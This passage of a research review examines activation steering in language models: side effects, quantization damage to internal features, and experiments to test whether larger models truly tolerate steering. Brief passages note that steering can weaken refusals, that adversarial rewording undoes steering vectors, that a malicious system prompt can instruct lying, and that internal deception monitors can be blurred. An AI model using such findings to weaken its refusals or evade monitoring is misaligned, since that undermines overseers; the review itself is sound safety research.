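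A selective version of the method, which rotated only activations that already pointed towards refusal, kept perplexity closer to normal in both small models. Qwen2.5-3B still lost accuracy on several benchmarks when activations were rotated by between 160° and 280°. On mathematics problems, some of this loss occurred because the model often found the correct answer but didn't present it in the required form.

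The results suggest a difference between models with 3 billion parameters and those with at least 7 billion. All the larger models stayed coherent, so the results don't show that steering keeps getting safer above 7 billion.

### Is prompting cheaper than steering?

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. It didn't reduce accuracy in either model, but it raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 in the 8B model and 0.02 in the 70B model, while steering raised it by about 0.5 in both. Prompting may therefore have preserved accuracy simply because it changed behaviour so little.

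Yang and colleagues made a better comparison by testing the adjustable methods at several strengths. They compared 19 activation steering methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed a target concept. The researchers also averaged the losses on 11 measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics and bias.

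The stronger kind of prompting used another language model to turn each concept into a short set of instructions. In both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompting also had a larger average side effect. Some steering methods did better than prompting on particular measures, so the result depends partly on giving all 11 measures equal weight.

The table shows four methods in the 2B model, each at the strength that gave its best overall score. Relevance, also scored from 0 to 2, measures whether the answer still addresses the user's instruction. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. A-PSR is a steering method that learns its directions and varies the strength from token to token.

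| Method | Gain in concept | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The standard steering method, a difference-of-means vector, had a third of the effect of prompting and reduced the relevance of answers more than twice as much. Trained interventions generally did better, perhaps because training directly penalises bad answers. A-PSR had a stronger effect than prompting but also reduced relevance more.

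The last column gives the average for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference-of-means vector was about as effective in these languages as in English, but it reduced relevance more than twice as much. A developer who tested it only in English would underestimate this loss of relevance.

Prompting is an alternative to steering only when the developer controls the prompt and the model follows it. Herbster and colleagues used steering to counter a malicious system prompt, where an instruction to be honest would have conflicted with an instruction to lie. They attribute much of steering's poor performance in earlier studies to weak training examples and poorly chosen layers.

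Yang and colleagues' experiments also allow side effects to be compared across model sizes relative to the steering effect achieved. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the full range of each measure. Both models therefore had side effects of about 0.09 per unit of gain. A-PSR acts on every layer, so this comparison avoids the problem of steering two models at different relative depths, but it covers only one method and two model sizes.

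## Does tolerance hide side effects?

A steered or compressed model can pass the usual tests even though it has changed in other ways. The best evidence comes from Ong and colleagues, who found that steering one behaviour shifted dozens of others in text that still read normally. It is much less clear whether more of these changes go unnoticed in larger models than in smaller ones.

A side effect of an intervention can go unnoticed in three ways. The intervention may change the model's internal features without changing its output. It may change behaviour that the benchmark doesn't measure. Or it may cause no problem until something else also disturbs the model.

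### Degraded features behind good perplexity

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether a model that predicts text equally well after its weights are rounded still works the same way inside. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits, ran the original and rounded versions on the same text, and used the same sparse autoencoder for both versions of each model to split their activations into latents. For each latent active on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan calculated the correlation between its activity before and after rounding, and classed it as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged below 0.5.

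| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M, change in perplexity | Pythia-70M, latents surviving | Gemma-2-2B, change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, latents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71% | 38.0% | +18% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | +46% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 18.7% of its active latents degraded. None fell below 0.5, so rounding damaged these features without destroying them.

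There is some reason to doubt the improvement. Gemma's perplexity before rounding was 459, compared with 14.6 for the older and smaller OPT-1.3B, also on Wikipedia text. Giving Gemma more context for each prediction lowered its perplexity to 46. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough, but figures this high suggest that something in the test setup made Gemma's predictions worse. The wider finding, that many latents change while perplexity barely changes, doesn't depend on perplexity improving.

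In the table, Gemma's perplexity worsened less than Pythia's at 6 bits, but Gemma kept fewer latents. This is only weak evidence that the larger model hides more damage, because the two models come from different families and have different autoencoders. The gap in latent survival also depends on the 0.9 cut-off. The average correlation at 6 bits was almost the same in both models, at 0.888 in Pythia and 0.891 in Gemma.

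Latents that never fire strongly were the most vulnerable. When Gemma was quantized to 6 bits, only 5% of the quarter with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount affected largely the same latents. Duan suggests that any disturbance of this kind obscures weak signals first. A steering vector may not follow this pattern, because it pushes activations in a single direction.

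### When does an internal change count as harm?

Duan didn't test whether the degraded latents affected the model's behavior. Duan cites a pruning study by Borobia and colleagues in which how well a feature survived did not necessarily predict how much the model depended on it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that whether an internal change is harmful depends on what someone wants to claim about the model. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and an intervention adds a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0. Then

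*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*,

and the result is exactly the same as before. If no later step responds to the change in any context, it does no harm to the model's users. A change that leaves the output alone could still mislead someone who monitors the model's internals. For example, a developer might use a latent as a warning sign of deception without knowing that quantization had blurred it.

Other changes are harmless only in the contexts that someone has tested. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes and illustrate them with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A, B and C. A difference-of-means vector moves an input from B to A, as intended, when a separate context signal is below 0.75. Above that, the steered network outputs C, which the unsteered network never does when the signal is below 1. A test with the signal at 0.5 would miss this problem. The example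 shows that dormant changes are possible, but the researchers built the network by hand, so it doesn't show that such changes are common.

### The right answer by an unusual route

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied a related problem in language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. An intervention may produce the intended answer through a pathway that the model never uses on normal text. To identify these cases with certainty, they planted pathways that had no effect on any test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed later activations outside their usual range. Liu and Chen then used interventions to switch answers, such as "he" to "she", and checked which successes disappeared when they turned the planted pathways off.

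Measuring how far the altered activation lay from natural ones did not help distinguish genuine successes from those that relied on a planted pathway. On the task with "he" and "she", the successes that relied on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small push change the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. An intervention that changes the activation only slightly may therefore still rely on a planted pathway.

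A better test repeated the run while holding each later neuron within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If most of the decision disappeared, the decision had depended on unusual activity. The test detected 80–94% of the false successes in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

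In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including those that added difference-of-means vectors, failed this test. This is good evidence that ordinary steering vectors rarely drive single neurons to abnormal values on these tasks, but it reveals little about unusual combinations of values. The failure rate was higher, at about 30% of successes on a grammar task, when Liu and Chen used optimisation to find a direction in Qwen2.5-7B but excluded the most obvious ones.

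Optimised interventions also relied on the planted pathways more often in the larger of two Pythia models. On the grammar task, the share of successes that came mainly from these pathways rose from 17–26% at 1.4 billion parameters to about 46% at 6.9 billion. Because the pathways were artificial, this shows what an optimiser can exploit but doesn't show that larger models naturally contain more of them.

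### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Most developers will care more about changes in what the model writes. Ong and colleagues measured these in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They applied each vector at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, which included ambiguous requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline harmful questions. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours. For every pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a line showing how the score for one changed as they steered the other more strongly. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

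The experiments used only intervention strengths at which the text passed a quality check, with perplexity no more than 20% above normal and little repetition. The side effects therefore appeared in answers that would pass a basic coherence check.

When pairs of behaviours were tested, steering one significantly changed the other in 33% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Some vectors changed many more behaviours than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed nine. The largest side effect in that model came from steering it to explain its policies clearly, which raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

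A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in these effects. Many vectors made answers either more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and explanation, or terser, with less of each. Length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern involves more than length. But about half of the significant side effects lay mostly outside this pattern, as did most of the effect on safety-related behaviours in the Gemma models. Ong and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that steering for harmless traits can weaken a model's refusals.

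The scores depend on the judge model. A second judge model ranked the answers it rated in nearly the same order. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the team's target for only four. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single effect.

### Why tolerance of noise proves little

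Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, while the median significant side effect was about 30 times as large. This ratio is rough because the random test was small and the median excludes effects too small to detect (below about 0.1 points). Still, the gap supports the suggestion from the lesion studies that tolerance of random disturbances is a poor guide to tolerance of meaningful vectors.

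Geometry explains much of the difference. In a space with *d* dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√*d* with any particular feature. Llama 2 7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the similarity is about 0.016. Very little of a random vector therefore points along any one feature, whereas a steering vector is meant to point along one.

The same calculation suggests one reason larger models might tolerate noise better without being any safer to steer. In a residual stream with 8,192 dimensions, the typical similarity falls to 0.011. Random noise of the same relative size would then disturb each feature less, but a vector aimed at a feature would affect it just as much as before.

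### Does the study show an effect of size?

Each vector had about 32 side effects in Gemma-3-12B and 22 in Gemma-3-4B, but the researchers could also steer the larger model harder. The quality check allowed strengths of up to 10% of the typical activation length in the larger model and 6% in the smaller one. Because these ranges differ, Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within a model, and their study can't show whether side effects increase with model size. The limit was as high as 80% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the model family may affect the limit far more than the number of parameters does.

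The different limits suggest one way tolerance could lead to more side effects. If developers increase the strength until the text gets worse, they will steer a tolerant model harder, and its other behaviours may change more before they see a reason to stop.

### Opposite effects in the two directions

Steering a model towards behaviour A can strengthen behaviour B even though steering it towards B weakens A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the behaviour pairs where both were significant.

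The usual way to predict side effects is to check the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This similarity is the same whether A is compared to B or B to A, so it can't predict cases where A affects B one way and B affects A the opposite way. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. Vectors more similar to the refusal direction didn't increase refusals more, so low similarity to that direction doesn't show that a vector is safe.

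### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that can differ between the two directions. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, they trained a matrix *W* that predicts how activations change over the next four or five layers. They also trained a probe *r*<sub>j</sub> for each behaviour, which estimates from the later activations how strongly the text shows that behaviour. The predicted effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

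*M̂*<sub>ij</sub> = (*Wv*<sub>i</sub>) · *r*<sub>j</sub>,

where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the steering vector. A positive value means that steering *i* should strengthen *j*. The method needs no steered text, and it works even for behaviours that no one has managed to steer.

The table compares the forecast with raw cosine similarity on steering vectors whose side effects were not used to tune the forecast. The first three rows give rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The next two rows cover the 10% of side effects that each method predicted would be largest.

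| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering of side effects, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Ordering of side effects, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Correct direction, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Correct direction, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Largest tenth of side effects that the forecast flags | 19% | 23% | 18% |

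The forecast ranks side effects better than cosine similarity does. It also predicts their direction better than always guessing the more common direction, which is right 50–58% of the time. Its advantage over cosine similarity in predicting direction is too small to distinguish from chance.

The last row shows the forecast's main weakness for safety testing. A developer who checked only the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest would miss about four fifths of the largest real ones. The behaviours that usually change most under steering are a better guide to where large effects will occur, but identifying them requires steering the model many times. Developers can use the forecast to help decide what to test first, but they still need to run the tests.

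### When a second disturbance arrives

A model may also tolerate a steering vector but have little tolerance left for other disturbances. Suppose an answer stays correct until disturbances add up to 10 units. A steering vector that contributes 7 units wouldn't change the answer by itself, nor would a typing error that contributes 4, but together they would. A larger model with a limit of 20 would still answer correctly with both. But if its developer saw no damage and raised the steering to 17, the same typing error would change the answer again.

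Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested steered models on reworded questions. They used five models, four ways of making steering vectors and six sets of yes-or-no questions, each about a trait such as conscientiousness. An automated attack searched for word or character replacements that kept the meaning similar but made the steered model less likely to give the answer showing the trait. It stopped once the probability of that answer fell below 30%.

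The table gives averages over the six traits for difference-of-means vectors. The first three numeric columns show the probability of the answer that matches the trait.

| Model | Unsteered, original question | Steered, original question | Steered, reworded question | Questions on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 75% | 27% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67% | 74% | 26% | 79% |
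| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 75% | 14% | 70% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79% | 85% | 23% | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87% | 88% | 17% | 83% |

Larger models were no harder to attack. But the table doesn't show that steering made any of them easier to attack, because Le and Le give the unsteered probabilities only for the original questions. The vector had barely changed several models' answers, so the attack may mostly have reversed answers they would have given without steering.

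A second measure isolates the vector's effect by comparing the steered and unsteered model on the same reworded question. In Llama-3.2-3B, a difference-of-means vector pushed towards the trait on 89% of the original questions but only 50% of the reworded ones, averaged over the three traits reported in detail. In Qwen3-14B the share fell from 75% to 41%, so the vector pushed the wrong way more often than the right way on reworded questions. The share fell less in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 58% to 49%, but the vector was close to chance even on the original questions. That model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it may not behave like an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model.

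Size doesn't appear to have helped, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because Le and Le used the same multiplier in every model, which may have made the intervention relatively weaker in some. They also searched for the most damaging wording, and ordinary typing errors would probably do less harm. Some failures occur without any rewording. Braun points out that a vector can work well on average and still have the opposite effect on some inputs.

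These results concern the loss of the intended effect, not a new side effect. They still matter for safety because a vector that keeps a model honest in testing could stop working when a user phrases a question differently.

Le and Le also reworded the examples used to build the vectors. An automatic method for choosing the steering layer then made worse choices, especially in Qwen3-14B. With difference-of-means vectors in that model, the method chose a layer within two of the best one on the original text, but about 9 to 17 layers away on the reworded text. In Llama-3.2-3B, its choice was never more than about three layers away. Vectors built from reworded examples recovered some of the lost steering effect, most consistently in the mid-sized and larger models, but a developer would have needed another way to find the right layer.

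### The case that side effects are manageable

Side effects that follow a pattern are easier to check for than random ones. Ong and colleagues estimate that the effects in each model amount to about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the data. They also found similar side effects in separate halves of the prompts. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by testing a few well-chosen behaviours, as long as the tests measured safety separately from how elaborate the answers are.

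Internal damage is also partly predictable. Duan used only each latent's activity in the original Gemma-2-2B to predict which latents would survive rounding to 6 bits. The predictions scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Developers can also try to reduce side effects in advance. Nguyen and colleagues estimate from the normal variation in a model's activations which directions are most disruptive to change, then find the least disruptive change that still achieves a chosen amount of steering. How well this protects a particular behaviour depends on how closely the general estimate of disruption matches the harm to that behaviour.

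If larger models stay coherent under stronger steering, their side effects may be easier to measure. A judge can score a fluent answer on dozens of behaviours, but can't easily tell whether a model producing gibberish has become less honest or less cautious. This helps only developers who run such tests. Developers who check only fluency are less likely to notice that something has gone wrong if the model stays coherent.

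## Which experiments would separate real tolerance from hidden damage?

To find out whether larger models really tolerate steering better, researchers would have to steer models of different sizes to the same intended effect, then look for side effects that ordinary tests miss. Existing studies have done parts of this, usually in one or two models at a time. Five tests on a single model family could distinguish between the main explanations.

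### Three hypotheses

Suppose the same steering strength causes fewer visible side effects in a larger model. There are three likely reasons:

- Selective damping: the larger model weakens side effects more than the intended effect, so its side-effect ratio is lower.
- Masking: steering disturbs the larger model just as much, but other components compensate for the damage or the tests don't measure it.
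- No size effect: the larger model received a relatively weaker disturbance, and the difference disappears when researchers match the two.

| Test | Selective damping predicts | Masking predicts | No size effect predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare side effects at an equal intended effect | Fewer in larger models | Fewer in larger models on standard tests | About the same at every size |
| Hold compensating components at their normal outputs | Few new side effects | Many new side effects, especially in larger models | Similar new side effects at every size |
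| Add a mild second disturbance | Combined loss close to the sum | Combined loss above the sum, especially in larger models | Similar excess at every size |
| Compare internal probes with behaviour | Both show fewer side effects in larger models | Only behaviour shows fewer | Neither changes with size |
| Steer with unrelated vectors of equal length | Larger models show weaker effects on probes and behaviour | Larger models show weaker effects on behaviour only | Similar effects at every size |

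Larger models could instead show more side effects than smaller ones for the same intended effect. Different behaviours could also fit different hypotheses, so researchers should report results for each behaviour as well as the average.

### Comparing models at an equal intended effect

The models should differ in size and as little else as possible. The Pythia family suits this because its models were all trained on the same data in the same order. They are base models, so researchers would have to test them on tasks they can do, such as completing a sentence, and then repeat the test on an instruction-tuned family.

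The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose about ten behaviours or concepts, and build a difference-of-means vector for each one from the same examples in every model.
2. Use one set of prompts to choose the steering layer in each model, and new prompts for everything that follows.
3. Steer at several strengths in both directions, setting each strength as a fraction of the activation's length.
4. Measure the intended effect *T*(*s*) and the side effects *S*(*s*) at each strength *s*. Find the strength *s*\* at which *T*(*s*\*) equals a target chosen in advance for all models, and report *S*(*s*\*).

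The last step usually means interpolating between two tested strengths, as Gupta and colleagues did to compare models at an equal deficit. The target has to be low enough for most vectors to reach it in every model. Wu and colleagues found that the intended effect rises with strength, peaks and then declines, so a model can produce the same effect at two strengths, and researchers should use the lower one. They should also report the vectors that never reach the target, because leaving them out would bias the comparison in favor of whichever model has more of them.

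One measure of side effects that takes little compute is how far steering shifts the model's next-token predictions on unrelated text. Billa measured this shift on 50 such prompts as a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) and divided the intended effect by it. A higher ratio means a smaller side effect for the same intended effect.

Side effects can also be improvements. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions raised scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the steering direction removed or reversed these gains. If researchers average the changes, gains on some tests will hide losses on others. It is safer to report the average absolute change and list the harmful changes separately.

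### Holding the compensating components fixed

If other components are masking a side effect, it should appear when researchers stop those components from responding. Gupta and colleagues did this after ablating heads in Pythia, and nearly the same procedure would work with steering.

The name task from the self-repair studies can serve as the unrelated ability. Researchers would steer the model, for example towards positive sentiment, and measure how far the correct name's margin over the other name falls. On a first set of prompts, they would identify the heads whose contributions shift in the correct name's favour and pick the smallest group that accounts for 90% of that shift. On new prompts, they would steer again, but replace those heads' outputs at the answer position with their outputs from the unsteered run and let all later computation run normally. Any fall in the margin beyond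 that from steering alone is a side effect that the heads had been offsetting.

Two controls from the ablation study also apply here. Holding fixed a similar number of heads that barely responded should make little difference. Replacing normal outputs with the same normal outputs should make no difference, and if it does, the code has a bug.

With steering, some of the selected heads may also help produce the intended effect, so researchers have to measure that effect again and adjust the steering strength if it has changed. They must also give the steered and unsteered models identical text, because once the steered model generates different words, the unsteered run no longer has a matching output for each head. This test therefore works best on fixed text, one prediction at a time.

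New side effects in this test would not prove masking, because selective damping could work through the same heads. If those heads reliably cancel a side effect, the user is no worse off, so the practical question is whether they still cancel it when something else also goes wrong.

### Adding a second disturbance

A model that is only just coping with a steering vector should have less room for a second problem. To test this, researchers need four runs: undisturbed, steered, with the second disturbance, and with both. If *L* is the loss in performance compared with the undisturbed run, then

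excess = *L*(both) − *L*(steering) − *L*(second disturbance).

For example, if steering alone lowers performance by 0.2 logits, light pruning alone lowers it by 0.1 and the two together lower it by 0.8, the combined loss is 0.5 logits more than the sum of the separate losses. Logits or log-probabilities are better measures than accuracy here, because a model's margin can shrink a long way before any answer changes.

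The second disturbance should be equally mild in every model. For pruning, researchers could remove randomly chosen heads until this alone lowers each model's score by about 0.1 logits, and average the results over several random selections. For reworded prompts, they should write the new versions before steering. The rewording attack by Le and Le instead tested the worst case. The unsteered model also has to answer the reworded prompts, or the effect of the wording will look like it came from steering.

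An excess can arise without any masking. If the loss grows with the square of the total disturbance, and *a* and *b* are the two disturbances as vectors, then

‖*a* + *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² + 2*a*·*b*.

The last term is the excess, which is positive in a model of any size whenever the two disturbances push in similar directions. The masking hypothesis predicts more specifically that the excess grows with model size, even though each disturbance alone causes little visible loss.

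### Comparing internal probes with behaviour

Researchers can train a probe for each behaviour on unsteered answers, as for the side-effect forecast, then steer the model and compare the change in the probe's estimate with the change in the text. If the estimate changes but the text doesn't, steering may have had a hidden side effect on that behaviour.

Disagreements between probe readings and the text are only candidates for hidden damage, because ordinary probes are unreliable on steered activations. Ong and colleagues steered their three models and applied probes trained on unsteered text. The rank correlation between the probes' readings and the side effects in the text was only 0.33 to 0.45. When they refitted the probes using the measured effects of other steering vectors, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Much of the original disagreement was therefore due to probe error,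 not hidden damage.

Refitting the probes to predict what appears in the text would train them to ignore internal changes that never reach it, which are the changes this test is meant to detect. It is better to keep the ordinary probes and check them against a known side effect. Researchers could add a small amount of a second vector, such as one for refusal, to the steering vector. If the probes detect the added refusal equally well at every model size, a difference between sizes in the main test is more credible.

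A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Billa's classifier was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the output. A hidden change therefore matters more if the second-disturbance test shows it can affect behaviour.

Experiments also need to compare internal side effects at an equal intended effect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) compares two groups of latents in Pythia-70M. Steering with the first group changed more later features on average than steering with the second (26.9 versus 22.6), but it also had a larger effect on the output. The number of changed features per unit of effect was almost the same, at 0.71 for the first group and 0.69 for the second.

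Experiments should also measure behaviours that aren't obviously related to the target. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), vectors for persistence and for judging risk each changed a measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but changed the measures of their own targets by 0.52 and 0.40 respectively. A study that measured only persistence would have missed the persistence vector's largest known effect.

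### Controls of equal length

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction to a model's activations will change its output. To show that an effect comes from a particular vector, researchers have to compare that vector's effect with those of other vectors of the same length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) has a good example of this comparison.

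The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English into Spanish. They gave each model ten worked examples of its task with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed what the task was. They then tried to restore the correct behaviour with a steering vector, which they made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on correct examples. Before looking at the results, they fixed the layer, strength, prompts and scoring. They tested each model on 64 new prompts.

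The table shows how far each direction moved the model towards the right answer. A score of 1 means the direction had the same effect as replacing the final token's activations at the steering layer and every later layer with those from the correct examples.

| Direction added, all of equal length | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The task's steering vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| A steering vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
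| The natural change between shuffled and correct examples | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| The same natural change, averaged over other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked, while in Qwen a vector for a different task worked at least as well. The two models had different tasks, so this may not be a general difference between them. But the Qwen results show that a random control isn't enough. The task's vector had three times the effect of the random direction, so it would have looked specific to its task if that had been the only comparison.

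A study of model size therefore needs at least three controls: a random direction, a steering vector for an unrelated behaviour, and a vector computed in the usual way but from examples randomly assigned to the two groups. Yang and colleagues used the third, which resembles real activations more closely than pure noise does but has no consistent meaning. Random directions alone are not enough, because a wider model may tolerate them better under all three hypotheses.

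Shih and colleagues also checked that small edits to activations can change a model's behavior. They trained a Qwen model to write down its current state as it followed a series of moves, then edited the activation that represented one part of that state. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar random edits. This makes the study's negative results more informative.

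### Subtracting the vector at a later layer

Shih and colleagues also tested whether a steering vector's effect lasts after the vector is removed. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place any changes the layers in between had made. If those layers had already turned the vector into a lasting change, such as a new representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction.

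The experiment tested seven vectors each in Qwen (28 layers) and Llama (32 layers), adding each vector and then subtracting it at a later layer. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the subtraction came at layers 22–24 in Qwen and layers 18–25 in Llama. By then, comparison vectors of the same length were also affecting the answer. Both models seem to keep depending on the added vector through most of their layers.

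The same test could show whether side effects behave differently from the intended effect. Researchers would subtract the vector at several relative depths in each model and track both effects. If the side effect survived an early subtraction but the intended effect didn't, the side effect would no longer depend on the vector by that depth, and later damping of the vector wouldn't remove it.

This version needs one more control because later layers may already have shrunk the vector, and subtracting all of it would then shift the activations in the opposite direction. Researchers could estimate the effect of that shift by subtracting the vector at the later layer without adding it first, or measure how much of the vector is left and subtract only that.

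### An example with four model sizes

Suppose a model family has versions with 1, 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The table below uses invented numbers, and each cell lists values from the smallest model to the largest. The top row is the same under all three hypotheses and shows visible side effects falling from 10 units to 4 at equal intervention strength, which a paper could easily report as greater tolerance.

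| Measurement | Selective damping | Masking | No size effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible side effects at equal strength | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 10, 8, 6, 4 |
| Intended effect at that strength | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 16, 12, 8 |
| Visible side effects at an intended effect of 20 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| The same, with compensating components held fixed | 11, 9, 7, 5 | 11, 11, 11, 11 | 11, 11, 11, 11 |
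| Side effects according to internal probes | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Excess loss with a second disturbance | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Matching the intended effect is enough to identify the case where model size makes no difference. The largest model showed 4 units of side effect only because the vector produced just 8 units of intended effect. Raising the intended effect to 20 units brings the side effect back to 10.

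Selective damping and masking give identical results unless researchers look inside the model or disturb it further. Under masking, the 27-billion-parameter model's visible side effect is 4 units, but it rises to 11 when the model's compensating components can't respond. A second disturbance also causes the model to lose 6 units more than expected.

Real results would probably be more mixed. If holding the components fixed revealed large side effects in the 27-billion-parameter model but the second disturbance caused no excess loss, the compensation would be robust, and the model would be tolerant for practical purposes. If the probes showed a constant side effect but neither of the other tests found anything, the most likely explanations would be probe error or an internal change that the model doesn't use.

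### What it would cost

The survey by Ong and colleagues, with about 128,000 answers per model, gives a basis for estimating the compute needed. For models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, they report 12 to 17 GPU-hours of generation and about 18 of judging for each of six prompt types, or roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model.

Repeating the whole survey in four models under five conditions (ordinary steering, steering with pruning, steering with reworded prompts, and two kinds of control vector) would take about 2.6 million answers. But the question about size doesn't require steering all 67 behaviours. With ten steered behaviours, the same 96 prompts and five strengths, and two answers at each strength instead of four, each condition needs

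10 × 96 × 5 × 2 = 9,600 answers,

or 48,000 per model for all five conditions and 192,000 for four models. A judge can still score every answer on all 67 behaviours. At the survey's rates, this would take about 270 to 310 GPU-hours in total. A 27-billion-parameter model would add to the generation time, though not to the judging time, which doesn't depend on the size of the steered model. Holding components fixed adds little, since the model reads fixed text and doesn't have to write anything.

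Researchers can test much of the design with even less compute by using next-token predictions. Billa's analysis of which concepts respond to steering took about two GPU-hours per model on one consumer graphics card. Shih and colleagues needed about one hour on a data-centre GPU for each experimental run. It would be sensible to start with these measurements and generate full answers only for the behaviours where the hypotheses still predict different results.

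### What could create a false trend

Even comparisons at matched strengths can be misleading. Many studies cap each vector's strength at the point where the text starts to deteriorate, but that limit depends on how disruptive the vector is. In Gemma-3-12B, Ong and colleagues could steer with some vectors only up to 2% of the activation's length and with others up to 6%. The vectors with the lower limit had more than twice the total side effects per unit of strength. Comparing each vector at its own limit would hide much of that difference, and comparing each model at its own limit could similarly hide differences between models.

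The size of a push can also be measured against the activation's natural change instead of its length. The vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 77 times as long as that change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the length of the natural change, the effect nearly vanished. Two models could therefore receive pushes that are equal relative to activation length but very different relative to natural change.

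The choice of steering layer can matter more than any other design choice. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, Billa measured 1.31 units of intended effect per unit of disruption at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B and essentially none at layer 13. For arithmetic, the figures were 0.84 at the better layer and 0.09 at the middle one. Steering every model at the same relative depth isn't a safe solution, because the best layer can vary. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that the best layers for switching between English and Chinese differed between models and between the two directions. It also tested only selected layers in its largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, and may have missed the best one. A fair comparison would require an equally thorough search for the best layer in every model.

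Scores from a judge model may not suit a side-effect ratio, which divides one change in score by another and so assumes that equal steps in score mean equal changes. Ong and colleagues don't assume this. They treat their judge's scores as a ranking, in which the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 3 to 4. Where possible, researchers should use outcomes that a program can count, such as refusals or correct answers. For other outcomes, they should have people rate a sample of answers from every model size, since a judge model might miss problems in a larger model's more polished writing.

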